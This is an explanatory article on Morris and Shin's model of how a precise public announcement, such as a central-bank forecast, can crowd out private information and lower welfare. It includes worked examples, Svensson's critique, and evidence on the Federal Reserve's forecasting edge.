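# The social value of public information when a dominant public signal crowds out private judgment

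## Public signals, private signals and the wish to match others

In economics, the social value of public information is what a group gains or loses when all its members receive the same piece of news, such as a central bank's forecast or a government's employment figures. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) describes a simple situation in which people have some information of their own and want their actions to fit both the facts and what others do. In that situation, a more accurate announcement can leave the group worse off, even though everyone in it reasons correctly.

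On average, more information does no harm to a person who decides alone. A walker with a better weather forecast chooses a better coat, and she can disregard the forecast if it is poor. She need not care whether other walkers have heard the same forecast unless her best choice depends on theirs.

### Two readings of one quantity

Take a shopkeeper who must print her price list for the coming year. She needs to know how much costs will rise across the economy. Economists call an unknown quantity of this kind the state and write it θ. She has two imperfect readings of it. The central bank publishes a forecast, which every other shopkeeper sees too; this is the public signal, y. Her own suppliers' invoices give her a second reading that nobody else sees, her private signal, x. Each signal is the state plus an error, which economists call noise:

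y = θ + η  and  x = θ + ε

In Morris and Shin's model, the errors follow a bell curve around zero, and each person's private error is independent of everyone else's and of the error in the announcement. Private errors therefore cancel out across thousands of shopkeepers, while an error in the forecast misleads them all in the same direction.

The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its noise, the variance being the average squared size of the error. The letter α stands for the precision of the public signal and β for that of the private one. If the shopkeeper knew nothing about θ beforehand, Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence) gives her best estimate as an average of the two signals, weighted by their precisions:

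E(θ) = (αy + βx) / (α + β)

Suppose the bank forecasts a rise of 2 percent and her invoices suggest 7 percent. The forecast typically misses by one percentage point, so its variance is 1 and its precision, α, is 1. The invoices typically miss by two points, so their variance is 4 and their precision, β, is 0.25. Her estimate is then (1 × 2 + 0.25 × 7) / 1.25, or 3 percent, with four-fifths of the weight on the forecast and one-fifth on the invoices. The expected squared error of this estimate is 1 / (α + β), or 0.8, compared with 1 for the forecast alone and 4 for the invoices alone. Raising either precision always reduces this error, as in the lone walker's case.

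Morris and Shin (2005), in *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, explain why losing even a source as weak as one shop's invoices matters, with an argument that goes back to Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay on dispersed knowledge. A shopkeeper cannot forecast the economy as well as a central bank can, but she knows her own small part of it better than the bank does. Combining the knowledge of many such people may give a clearer picture than any single institution can assemble.

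### What makes a signal public

Everyone must have seen the forecast, know that everyone has seen it, know that everyone knows this, and so on without end. Philosophers and game theorists call this condition common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates it with a class whose instructor will be late. Each student may have heard about the delay privately and believe that she alone knows. If one of them mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows what the others know and can plan around what they will do.

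Morris and Shin see the same effect in the bond market. The US Federal Reserve had for years published weekly figures for the money stock, the quantity of money in the economy, and in October 1979 it began to give them more weight in its policy. Vance Roley measured how far the three-month Treasury bill rate moved between 3:30 and 5 p.m. on announcement days, when the figure came out at 4:10. The variance of that movement was 0.0016 in the two years or so before the change and 0.0536 in the three years after it, more than thirty times as large. Morris and Shin think traders reacted because they knew that all other traders were watching the same number.

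The figures fit that reading but don't prove it, because the money stock had also become a better clue to the Federal Reserve's next move. Even a trader with no interest in other traders would have paid it more attention. A second example has the same weakness. George Perry found that two official labor-market surveys, one of households and one of business payrolls, track the job market about equally well, yet traders respond far more strongly to the payroll numbers. Traders also know that the Federal Reserve prefers those numbers, which could explain their response.

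### Keynes's newspaper contest

The classic picture of people trying to match one another comes from Keynes (1936), in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*. He likened professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs and the prize went to the reader whose choice came closest to the average choice. A sensible competitor tries to work out, in Keynes's words, "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". She does not simply vote for the faces that she or most people find prettiest, because the others are not voting on that basis. Keynes suspected that some players went several steps further. He argued that, similarly, it makes no sense to pay 25 for a share that you believe to be worth 30 if you also believe that the market will price it at 20 in three months.

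Economists call this property strategic complementarity, meaning that my best action rises when yours does. Milgrom and Roberts mention bank runs as an example, since each withdrawal gives other depositors more reason to withdraw. The shopkeeper faces a milder form. Her prices should follow her costs, but she loses customers if they are far above other shops' prices and forgoes profit if they are far below. So the more she expects others to raise their prices, the more she will raise her own.

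Morris and Shin put both motives into one rule. Each person chooses the action

a = (1 − r) E(θ) + r E(ā)

where ā is the average action of everyone and r, the coordination weight, is a number between 0 and 1. With r at 0 the shopkeeper cares only about costs. As r approaches 1 she is close to being a competitor in Keynes's contest, for whom the faces themselves hardly matter. Most of life lies somewhere between, and so does the model.

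The same example shows why this favors the public signal. The shopkeeper's own estimate of the cost increase is 3 percent. She has not seen the others' invoices, but she knows that they scatter around the true increase, which she puts at 3 percent. She also knows that the others have all read the forecast of 2 percent and give it four-fifths of the weight. So she expects their average estimate to be (1 × 2 + 0.25 × 3) / 1.25, or 2.2 percent. Her belief about other people's beliefs, which game theorists call a higher-order expectation, is much closer to the forecast than her own estimate is.

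If r is one half and the others charge what they estimate, her best price rise is midway between 3 and 2.2, at 2.6 percent. The forecast now accounts for 88 percent of her decision instead of 80. The other shopkeepers will also move their prices toward the forecast, which gives her reason to go a little further. She judges the bank's accuracy correctly, but she uses its forecast to predict both costs and other shopkeepers' prices, and it predicts their prices better. Morris and Shin call the extra weight overreaction, and they stress that it requires no wishful thinking or irrationality.

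### A paper for central bankers

The theory began as a contribution to a policy debate. Morris and Shin wrote the first version for an October 2000 conference in Frankfurt on the transparency of monetary policy. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, held the conference with the Center for Financial Studies. In the version that the Bundesbank issued, Shin and Morris (2000), *Welfare effects of public information*, an official body supplies information to get people in the private sector to act in line with the underlying state. By July 2001 the paper was called *The CNBC Effect*, after the American business-news channel, and Morris and Shin (2001) considered the news media and widely watched market participants as well as official statistics. The *American Economic Review* published it in December 2002 under a plainer title.

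The timing had to do with a change at many central banks, which had switched from targeting growth in the money stock to steering interest rates. A central bank directly controls only the overnight rate, which the economist Alan Blinder described as "relevant to virtually no economically interesting transactions". Mortgage and company loan rates depend on where lenders expect the overnight rate to go over the following years. To move those rates, a central bank must change expectations, and its public statements become one of its main tools. Blinder argued that these statements work best when the bank is open about its thinking.

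Morris and Shin accepted this account of how policy works, but warned that announcements that align everyone's expectations can also align them around a mistake. The danger is small when a central bank talks about its own intentions, which it knows well. It is larger when officials comment on matters such as the proper level of share prices, which Morris and Shin doubted officials could judge better than anyone else. Statistical agencies had already faced this problem. Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade balance figures because officials felt that noise in the monthly numbers was making financial markets too volatile. In Britain, critics blamed flawed earnings data for needlessly tight credit in the spring and summer of 1998.

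### Herding and sunspots

Morris and Shin's model is easily confused with older models of herding, or information cascades, in which people act one after another and each sees what the earlier ones did. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, give the example of three people who each hold a private hint about whether a new product is worth adopting. Ann follows her hint and adopts. Bob adopts as well. Carol's hint is unfavorable, but the two adoptions outweigh it, so she adopts too. She would have done so whatever her hint, so everyone after her learns nothing from her choice. Carol copies Ann and Bob only because their actions are evidence, not because she wants to match them. In Morris and Shin's model, everyone acts at the same time without seeing what others do, and the common information comes from an announcer. People also keep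 some weight on their own signals, whereas Carol ignores hers. Valuable private information is wasted in both models, which is why Morris and Shin called the two literatures complementary.

Economists use "sunspot" to mean a public event with no bearing on the state. *Do Sunspots Matter?* (Cass and Shell, 1983) showed that such events can still change outcomes in an economy whose markets are open only to the people alive at the time. If everyone expects everyone else to respond to the sunspot, responding is sensible. A central bank's forecast differs from a sunspot because it carries real information about the state, so it would not be sensible to advise people to ignore it. The model also has a single equilibrium, meaning only one pattern of behavior in which each person does the best she can given what the rest do. The harm therefore does not come from people settling on a bad outcome when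 a good one was available.

### An authority joins the contest

In their 2005 paper, Morris and Shin returned to Keynes's newspaper competition and added a widely followed authority who announces which faces are the prettiest. Whether or not the authority has good taste, all the readers have heard the verdict and know that the others have too, so they vote for the authority's favorites even when they privately disagree. The public signal crowds out the use of private information, which people have but give too little weight. In the 2002 model, where people want to match the state as well as each other, this tendency is weaker but can still be strong enough for a more precise announcement to lower the group's welfare.

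A reader who knows that she will vote with the authority also has little reason to study the photographs. The authority's view then crowds out the gathering of private information. This is a separate loss, because people cannot later use information they never collected, even if the authority stops giving its view. Morris and Shin mention this only in the closing remarks of their 2002 paper, where they observe that people will pay less for private information when they expect to use it less.

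The newspaper's editor also learns less about which faces the public finds pretty than if readers had voted sincerely, because the totals now mostly reflect the authority's opinion. Economists call what an observer can learn from the vote its signal value. A central bank acts as both the authority and the editor, because it announces its view of the economy and then studies prices and surveys to find out how the economy is doing. The better it has managed people's expectations, Morris and Shin wrote, "the more the central bank will see merely its own reflection". They admitted that evidence of such a loss of signal value at actual central banks was hard to find, and called their case "conjectural and speculative".

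## How a more precise announcement can lower welfare

A shopkeeper who follows the rule a = (1 − r)E(θ) + rE(ā) does the best she can for herself, but the shopkeepers may not do well as a group. To find out whether they do, Morris and Shin start with each person's potential gains and losses, from which the rule is derived.

### The payoff

Person i's payoff is

uᵢ = −(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄)

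The first term is her loss from missing the state, which grows with the square of her error, so an error of two points causes four times the loss of an error of one. The second term represents Keynes's newspaper competition. Lᵢ is the average squared distance between her action and everyone's, and L̄ is the population average of Lᵢ. This term lowers her payoff when Lᵢ is above that average and raises it when Lᵢ is below.

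Suppose three shops raise their prices by 2, 3 and 4 percent. The average squared distance from the three increases, including the shop's own, is 2/3 for the middle shop and 5/3 for each of the others, and the overall average is 4/3. The middle shop gains 2/3 by being closer than average, and the other two lose 1/3 each by being further away, so the total is zero. The total would also be zero if all three shops chose 3 percent, or if all three chose 30 percent, because no shop would gain or lose.

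The matching terms therefore cancel when Morris and Shin average the payoffs across the population. They divide what remains by 1 − r, which only changes the units, and get

W = −(average of (aᵢ − θ)²)

Everyone wants to match the others, but the group gains nothing when they succeed. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, trace the harm to this assumption and give examples where matching benefits the group and better public information always helps.

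The decision rule follows from the same payoff. One shopkeeper among thousands cannot change ā or L̄. If she raises her own price slightly, her loss changes at the rate 2(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ) + 2r(aᵢ − ā). She knows neither θ nor ā, so she picks the price at which she expects this rate to be zero, which is (1 − r)E(θ) + rE(ā).

If everyone knew θ, they would all choose θ. That would be the best choice for each person, and welfare would be zero, its highest possible value. Individual and group interests conflict only when people are uncertain about θ and have information of their own. If the announcement is their only information, everyone's best estimate of θ is y, everyone knows this, and they all choose y. Welfare is then −1/α, so a more precise announcement always raises it.

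The same decision rule appears in the "island economy" model of Edmund Phelps and Robert Lucas, which involves no contest. Sellers on each island supply more when the local price is high relative to what they believe prices are elsewhere. Buyers' demand rises with their estimate of the money supply, θ, and falls with the local price. Setting supply equal to demand gives Morris and Shin's rule for the local price, with r = b/(b + c), where b measures how strongly sellers respond and c how strongly buyers do. Morris and Shin found no clear counterpart to their welfare measure in this model, but their results still describe how closely the islands' prices follow the money supply.

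### The weight on the public signal

To find out how people use their two signals, Morris and Shin guess the form of the answer and then check it. Suppose everyone else gives the announcement a weight w and her own signal the rest:

aⱼ = wy + (1 − w)xⱼ

Private errors cancel in a large population, so the average action is wy + (1 − w)θ. The shopkeeper knows y but has to estimate θ, so she expects an average action of wy + (1 − w)E(θ). Putting this into the decision rule gives

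a = (1 − rw)E(θ) + rwy

Her estimate E(θ) gives her private signal the weight β/(α + β). In her action, that signal therefore has the weight (1 − rw)β/(α + β). In equilibrium she uses the same w as everyone else, so this must equal 1 − w:

1 − w = (1 − rw)β / (α + β)

Solving for w gives the public weight:

w = α / (α + (1 − r)β)

Someone who only wanted to estimate θ would give the announcement the Bayesian weight, α/(α + β). The weight people actually give it differs only in that β is multiplied by 1 − r, so they act as if their private signals were less precise than they know them to be. At r = 0.75, they act as if those signals had a quarter of their true precision.

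The shopkeeper in the earlier example, with α = 1, β = 0.25 and r = 0.5, raised the forecast's weight from 0.8 to 0.88 because other people use it too. If they keep adjusting in the same way, her best weight rises to 0.888, then 0.8888, and settles at 8/9. At that weight, she raises her prices by 2.56 percent, although she expects costs to rise by 3 percent.

The gap between the public weight and the Bayesian weight measures her overreaction:

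rαβ / [(α + β)(α + (1 − r)β)]

The shift in weight is zero if r is zero, because she then has no interest in the others. It is also zero if either signal is missing, because she then has only one signal to use.

Matching coefficients also solves the model when people care about particular neighbors instead of the whole crowd. In *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, Murayama (2025) finds that the weight a person puts on the public signal rises with her wish to match her neighbors, with their wish to match theirs, and so on. If everyone's total wish to match is the same, the answer reduces to the formula above. In a network with a small, tightly connected core, the core members overreact most, and outsiders who need to stay close to them take on some of their error. Murayama shows that a noisy announcement can hurt the group in such a network even if successful matching counts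 toward welfare.

### Guesses about other people's guesses

Morris and Shin also reach the public weight by a second route, which brings out the part that higher-order expectations play. The average action ā is itself the result of everyone applying the decision rule, so the rule can replace ā inside itself, again and again. With Ē standing for the average expectation in the population, this gives

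a = (1 − r)[E(θ) + rE(Ē(θ)) + r²E(Ē(Ē(θ))) + …]

The first term in the brackets is the shopkeeper's own estimate of θ. After it comes what she expects the average estimate to be, then what she expects people on average to expect the average estimate to be, and so on. These figures are 3, 2.2, 2.04 and 2.008 percent, each one-fifth as far from the forecast of 2 percent as the one before. That fraction is β/(α + β), the weight that her private signal gets in an ordinary estimate.

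At r = 0.5, she gives the successive guesses weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the weighted guesses add up to 2.56 percent, as before. In general, her private signal has a weight of β/(α + β) in the first guess, the square of that in the second and the cube in the third. Adding up the whole series again gives w = α/(α + (1 − r)β). This derivation does not assume a form for people's strategies, so Morris and Shin use it to show that the equilibrium is unique.

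In *Characterizing Social Value of Information*, Ui and Yoshizawa (2013) prove that equilibrium is unique in a wider class of games. They use Roy Radner's 1962 theorem that a team whose members share a single goal has only one equilibrium, which is also the team's best possible outcome. The theorem applies because people in these games respond to one another exactly as the members of a suitably chosen team would. The shopkeepers therefore behave like an efficient team, but one that values matching for its own sake, while Morris and Shin's welfare measure gives matching no weight of its own.

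Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, represent the drift toward the announcement as a token that moves from one square to another. The token starts on θ, the true state. In each round it stays there with probability β/(α + β) and otherwise moves to y, the announcement, where it remains. The probability that it is still on θ after n rounds equals the weight that the nth-order average expectation gives to the true state. If the two signals are equally precise, that weight is 1/2 after one round, 1/4 after two and less than 1/1000 after ten.

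A person's best guess today of what she will expect tomorrow is whatever she expects now. Statisticians call this the law of iterated expectations. The average expectation of a group whose members have different information does not obey this law. If it did, every guess in the shopkeeper's series would equal her own estimate of 3 percent, and she would not overreact.

The drift toward the public signal doesn't depend much on assuming a normal distribution. Allen and colleagues cite a 1998 proof by Dov Samet that, if everyone starts from the same prior beliefs, repeated average expectations converge to the expectation based on public information alone, whatever the distribution. With some distributions, though, a single round of averaging can move away from the public signal.

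In Allen and colleagues' model of share prices, traders plan to sell in the next period, so they care more about the next price than about the asset's final value. They gain nothing directly from matching one another, but today's price still depends on the average expectation of tomorrow's price, which depends on the average expectation of the price after that. Prices are therefore biased toward public information and adjust slowly when the asset's true value changes.

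### Welfare in equilibrium

With the public weight in hand, the welfare calculation is short. Each person misses the state by wη + (1 − w)ε, where η is the error in the announcement and ε the error in her own signal. The errors are independent, with variances 1/α and 1/β, so her average squared miss is

w²/α + (1 − w)²/β

Substituting for w and putting a minus sign in front gives expected welfare as a function of the announcement's precision:

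V(α) = −[α + (1 − r)²β] / [α + (1 − r)β]²

The loss has two parts. The first is the unavoidable error, 1/(α + β), which is the smallest average squared miss these signals allow and is achieved by the Bayesian weight. Any other weight adds a second part, here the loss from overreaction, equal to the squared distance from the Bayesian weight multiplied by 1/α + 1/β. A more precise announcement always reduces the unavoidable error. The loss from overreaction is zero when there is no announcement, rises as people begin to rely on one, and falls back toward zero as the announcement becomes accurate enough to justify that reliance. A more precise announcement lowers welfare when the loss from overreaction rises faster than the unavoidable error falls.

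The slope of V(α) shows where that happens:

V′(α) = [α − (2r − 1)(1 − r)β] / [α + (1 − r)β]³

The denominator is positive, so a small improvement in the announcement does harm exactly when

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right-hand side is positive only if r is above one half, meaning that people care more about matching each other than about matching the state, but still care about both. Morris and Shin thought r might be rising. They cited Paul Krugman, who had suggested in 2001 that firms were starting to make investment decisions in the hair-trigger way that financial investors do.

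A case with β = 1 and r = 0.75 shows the sizes involved. With β = 1, private signals typically miss by one point. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information: Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*, plots welfare for r = 0.75 because this value gives the widest range of α/β in which more precise public information lowers welfare.

| Precision of announcement (α) | Bayesian weight | Public weight (w) | Unavoidable error | Cost of overreaction | Welfare |
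|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no announcement) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.44 | −1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.68 |

An announcement with a precision of 1/8 typically misses by 2.8 points, far more than anyone's private signal does, but it still contains some information. People who used it sensibly would give it one-ninth of the weight and reduce their average squared miss from 1 to 0.89. In equilibrium they give it one-third, and the average squared miss rises to 1.33. Raising the precision above 1/8 helps, but the group remains worse off than with no announcement until the precision reaches 1/2. At a precision of 1, the announcement is as good as a private signal and the group is clearly better off with it. People still overreact, giving it 80 percent of the weight when it deserves half, but the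 harm from overreacting is now smaller than the benefit of the information.

### Why better private information always helps

Making either signal more precise has two effects. The signal contains less noise, which reduces errors even if people use it as before, and people give it more weight. Both effects are good for a private signal, because people give it too little weight, but they can conflict for the announcement, because people already rely on it too much.

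Morris and Shin confirm this by working out how welfare changes with β. The slope is

(1 − r)[(1 + r)α + (1 − r)²β] / [α + (1 − r)β]³

Every part of it is positive, so more accurate invoices always benefit shopkeepers as a group, however strongly they want to match one another.

But better private information also makes a more precise announcement more likely to do harm, because the harm condition depends on the ratio α/β. At r = 0.75 and β = 1, extra precision in the announcement reduces welfare only while α is below 1/8. At β = 8, it reduces welfare until α reaches 1. People who already know a good deal stand to lose most from a mediocre forecast. People with no private information rely entirely on the announcement whatever r is, so they always gain when it becomes more precise.

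### Silence or the greatest possible precision

A central bank can rarely make its forecasts as accurate as it likes, so suppose it can choose any precision up to some ceiling. When r is above one half, welfare first falls and then rises as precision increases, so the best choice is either the lowest precision or the ceiling. Morris and Shin call this a "bang-bang" solution.

Take β = 1 and r = 0.75 again. If the bank can reach a precision of at most 0.4, publishing its best forecast gives welfare of −1.09. Silence gives −1, so the bank should publish nothing. If it can reach 0.6, its best forecast gives −0.92, and it should publish that. It should not deliberately blur its forecast in either case. A bank that could reveal θ exactly would bring welfare to zero, so full disclosure remains the ideal, as *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) notes.

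The ceiling at which silence stops being the better choice is the precision at which V(α) equals −1/β, the welfare without an announcement:

α = (2r − 1)β

Morris, Shin and Tong (2006), in a reply to Svensson, call this the hurdle rate and point out that it can be quite high when r is close to 1. The hurdle rate matters to a bank deciding whether to make announcements at all, while the harm condition concerns a bank that already makes them and could be slightly more accurate. The hurdle can therefore be high even though the right-hand side of the harm condition shrinks toward zero as r approaches 1. At r = 0.95 and β = 1, for instance, welfare falls only until α reaches 0.045. By then it has dropped from −1 to about −5.3, because people give nearly half the weight to an announcement that deserves about 4 percent. Further increases in α raise welfare, but it doesn't return to −1 until α reaches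 0.9.

Morris and Shin concluded, as a rule of thumb, that when the private sector is already very well informed, officials should not publish more unless they are confident of being very precise. The case against publishing is stronger if accurate figures are costly to produce. They also noted that an official body that foresees a strong overreaction may reduce the precision of what it publishes, so better private information can lead to worse public information. How often real announcements are too imprecise to raise welfare is an empirical question that can't be answered from the model alone.

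### Simpler signals and shared errors

A more reliable announcement can lower welfare even when signal errors do not follow a bell curve. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Web Appendix for "Social Value of Public Information"*, show this in a case with two people, where the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability and each signal is either right or wrong. The result again requires r to be between one half and 1, and it also requires very accurate private signals. Even at r = 0.75, the value most favorable to the result, each must be right at least 97.1 percent of the time. If they are right 99 percent of the time, the appendix's formula implies that welfare falls as the announcement's accuracy rises from 50 to about 91 percent, and rises with accuracy after that.

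The basic model also assumes that one person's private error reveals nothing about another's. In practice private signals often share errors, as when many shops buy from the same wholesaler. Morris and Shin therefore allow two people's errors in a private signal to have a correlation c, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. Each person then treats the signal as if its precision were multiplied by

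(1 − r) / (1 − rc)

With r = 0.75, the multiplier is 0.25 when errors are uncorrelated, 0.4 when their correlation c is 0.5, and 0.77 when c is 0.9. As c approaches 1, the multiplier approaches 1, the value for a public signal. The more two people's private sources have in common, the better each person can predict the other's action from their own source, and the more both rely on their sources. In this sense, a signal can be partly public even if nobody has announced it.

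### When people want to differ

Sometimes a person's best action falls when others' actions rise. A market trader deciding how many strawberries to bring wants to bring fewer if she expects the other stalls to be full of them. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes. Morris and Shin represent them with the rule

a = E(θ) − sE(ā)

where s is a positive number that measures how strongly people want to avoid doing what others do. Matching coefficients as before, they find that everyone scales down her action by a factor of 1 + s to allow for the others. Of what remains, the public signal has a share of

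α / (α + (1 + s)β)

People now give their private signals more weight than the signals' precision as evidence about the state justifies. If the two signals are equally precise and s is 1, the announcement gets one-third of the weight instead of half. A forecast of fine weather gives the strawberry seller reason to expect many customers, but also many strawberries on other stalls. What her own regulars have told her gives her no reason to expect more strawberries on other stalls.

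Leaning toward private signals does not necessarily hurt the group. Morris and Shin use an example from Radner's 1962 paper, in which two team members want to keep their errors small and lose more if both err in the same direction. An error in a public signal pushes both the same way, whereas their private errors can partly offset each other. Because the two share one goal, they are right to lean toward their private signals. Angeletos and Pavan find the same in a competitive economy where producers must decide how much to make before they know demand. Output varies more across producers than it would if everyone relied on the public signal, but no more than it should, and more precise information, public or private, raises welfare.

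## How large the harmful range is

In July 2004 *The Economist* covered Morris and Shin's result under the headline "It's not always good to talk". Lars Svensson, an economist at Princeton, thought the coverage got the result backwards. Unlike other critics, who had changed the model, he kept it and its measure of welfare, and asked how imprecise an announcement must be for a small gain in precision to lower welfare.

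### The one-eighth limit

The harm condition is easiest to meet at r = 3/4, where the announcement must still be less than one-eighth as precise as a single person's private signal.

| Coordination weight (r) | A small improvement does harm if α/β is below | The announcement is worse than silence if α/β is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.625 | 0.094 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.875 | 0.094 | 0.75 |
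| 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.90 |

A forecast with one-eighth the precision has eight times the variance, so its typical miss is 2.8 times as large. The shopkeepers' invoices typically miss by two points, so even at the worst value of r, a slightly better forecast can hurt the shopkeepers only if the existing forecast typically misses by more than 5.7 points. Svensson complained that Morris and Shin drew the boundary of the harmful region too flat in their diagram, which made the region look larger than it is.

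The last column gives the hurdle rate as a share of β. This share is always below 1, so an announcement as precise as a private signal is always better than no announcement.

Svensson also doubted that silence was a real option, because government agencies and private forecasters publish a great deal whatever the central bank does. He had already made this point in Svensson (2003), *Comment on Jeffrey D. Amato and Hyun Song Shin*. Existing public information makes it easier for a new announcement to raise welfare. If β = 1, r = 0.75 and other public sources have a combined precision of 0.05, people already overreact to those sources, and welfare is −1.25, compared with −1 without any public information. An independent forecast from the bank then leaves the group better off if it raises total precision above 0.25. Without the other sources, the threshold would be 0.5. If the other sources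 have a precision of 0.125, any additional precision helps.

### How good central-bank forecasts are

Svensson thought it extremely unlikely that real central banks fall below these limits. They spend far more on collecting and analyzing economic data than any private firm or person does, so he regarded equal precision as a conservative assumption. He also cited *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 2000), which found that the Federal Reserve knew a good deal about inflation that commercial forecasters did not.

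The Federal Reserve's staff prepare forecasts before each meeting of its interest-rate committee and release them about five years later. *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 1996), an earlier version of the study, used staff forecasts from 1965 to 1991 to test whether the gap between the staff's forecast and a commercial one predicted the commercial forecaster's error. It did, and beyond the current quarter the coefficient was usually between 1 and 1.5. When the staff expected inflation to be one percentage point higher than the commercial forecasters did, inflation exceeded the commercial forecast by at least that much on average, so someone who had both forecasts would have done best to discard the commercial one.

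That advantage has since shrunk. D'Agostino and Whelan extended the comparison to 2001 and found that the staff's lead had declined sharply after 1991 and remained only for the very near term. Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2019), in *Has the Information Channel of Monetary Policy Disappeared?*, repeated the comparison in overlapping windows of 60 meetings, using data from 1984 to 2015. They found that the staff's advantage in forecasting inflation and growth for the current and next quarters faded in the early 2000s. Binder and Sekkel (2024), in *Central bank forecasting*, surveyed research on the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada, and concluded that central banks' advantage appears to have weakened over time.

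The evidence is more mixed at longer horizons. Paul (2019), in *Does the Fed Know More about the Economy?*, found that Fed staff had little advantage in forecasting near-term growth but a large one four to five quarters ahead, where their forecast received a weight of up to 0.85. Hoesch and colleagues found only sporadic advantages two to four quarters ahead. Paul estimated a single set of weights for 1980 to 2013, so a strong early record could hide a later decline.

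Even with a weaker lead over professional forecasters, the Fed's forecasts are still far more than one-eighth as precise as a private person's. The most recent comparison, Chudik and Martínez García's *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, covers 318 Fed staff forecasts of consumer price inflation from July 1980 to December 2019. The staff's mean squared error was 1.63, compared with 1.58 for Blue Chip, a consensus of professional forecasters, and 1.54 for a simple average of the two.

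Most of any such error comes from shocks that nobody could foresee, so the two groups could have known very different amounts even if their totals are similar. The gain from averaging limits how large that difference can be. If each group's own noise is independent of the other's and of the shocks, the three figures imply noise variances of about 0.155 for the staff and 0.105 for Blue Chip, a ratio of 1.5. If the two groups share some of their noise, the ratio is closer to 1, whereas harm is possible only if it exceeds 8.

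The comparison is also demanding for the staff, because the Blue Chip consensus combines about 50 forecasters, whose individual errors partly cancel, while β is the precision of one person's signal. Professional forecasters also rely heavily on published data, which is part of the public signal in the model.

The staff may have lost some of its lead because disclosure succeeded. Hoesch and colleagues dated several of the breaks to periods when the Federal Reserve had begun to say more, for instance by giving guidance on future interest rates from August 2003. Forecasters who have absorbed what the bank tells them will do about as well as the bank, even if the bank's own forecasts are as accurate as before.

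### When the announcement repeats a common mistake

Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions about the original model and said that whether real announcements clear the hurdle rate is an empirical question. They then questioned both sides' assumption that the error in the announcement is unrelated to the errors in private signals. This assumption fails if the central bank shares a mistaken conventional wisdom.

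They gave an example with two people and r = 0.5. Each person sees

xᵢ = θ + ½z + ½εᵢ

where z is the shared mistake and εᵢ is the person's own error. The bank can gather two readings, θ + ωz and θ + ε꜀. The first contains the shared mistake to a degree set by ω, and the second has an independent error. All the error terms have a variance of 1. The bank can publish its best estimate from both readings,

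y₁ = θ + (ωz + ω²ε꜀) / (1 + ω²)

or it can ignore the first reading and publish only the second, y₂ = θ + ε꜀. The combined estimate y₁ is always the more precise of the two, with a variance of ω²/(1 + ω²) against 1.

Under y₂, the equilibrium weight on a person's own signal is 4/7. The average squared miss is then ½(4/7)² + (3/7)², which gives welfare of −17/49, or −0.347. Under y₁, Morris, Shin and Tong's formula for welfare is

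−ω²(17ω⁴ − 8ω³ + 18ω² − 4ω + 5) / [(7ω² − 4ω + 3)²(1 + ω²)]

At ω = 1 this comes to −28/72, or −0.389. People are worse off with the announcement even though its variance at this value is half that of y₂. A direct calculation gives the same number. People give their own signal a weight of 1/3 and the announcement 2/3. Both signals contain ½z, so the shared error enters their actions in full and adds 1/4 to the average squared miss. The independent errors add 5/36.

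Svensson preferred ω = ½. A bank that collected and averaged many private signals would cancel the individual errors and be left with θ + ½z. At ω = ½ the formula gives −0.2, and publishing the best estimate is clearly the better policy. The two policies do equally well at ω of about 0.81, and above that the less precise announcement is better.

| What the bank publishes | Weight on own signal | Smallest possible average squared miss | Welfare |
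|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.500 | −0.500 |
| Independent reading only (y₂) | 0.57 | 0.333 | −0.347 |
| Best estimate (y₁), ω = ½ | 0 | 0.200 | −0.200 |
| Best estimate (y₁), ω = 1 | 0.33 | 0.375 | −0.389 |

The third column gives the miss of someone who combined her two signals only to estimate θ. She too would prefer y₂ to y₁ at ω = 1, since her miss is 0.333 under y₂ and 0.375 under y₁. Overreaction adds about 0.014 to the miss under either announcement, so it explains almost none of the difference between them. The first reading is worthless to a person who already has her own signal and the second reading. When the bank mixes it in, it dilutes the second reading, which she lacks, with an error already in her own signal.

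Both announcements are also better than silence at every value of ω, so the example is a good argument for publishing what the public doesn't already know, rather than for publishing nothing. Morris, Shin and Tong left open which values of ω are reasonable and called for a more systematic study of the general case.

### A central bank that acts as well as speaks

In the original model, the bank influences people only through its announcements. James and Lawler (2011), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, also let the bank act on its information, and reached a much stronger conclusion than Morris and Shin did. If the bank acts as well as it can, publishing its information lowers welfare whatever the values of r, α and β, except when someone has perfect information.

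The bank sees a noisy reading of the state, now written z, and changes its policy by g = ρz. People want their actions to match θ + g, because the policy offsets part of what they would otherwise have to adjust to. The bank commits to ρ in advance and everyone knows its value, but nobody sees g before acting. If the bank says nothing, its best choice is ρ = −α/(α + β), where α is now the precision of z.

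In the shopkeeper's case, α is 1 and β is 0.25, so the bank offsets four-fifths of any rise in costs it detects. It detects a 2 percent rise and offsets 1.6 points. The shopkeeper's invoices suggest a 7 percent rise, and she has not heard the bank's forecast. Her best guess is that the bank also detected 7 percent and offset 5.6 points, so she raises her prices by the remaining 1.4 percent. Her 1.4 and the bank's 1.6 add up to 3 percent, the Bayesian estimate from both signals, although neither party has seen the other's signal.

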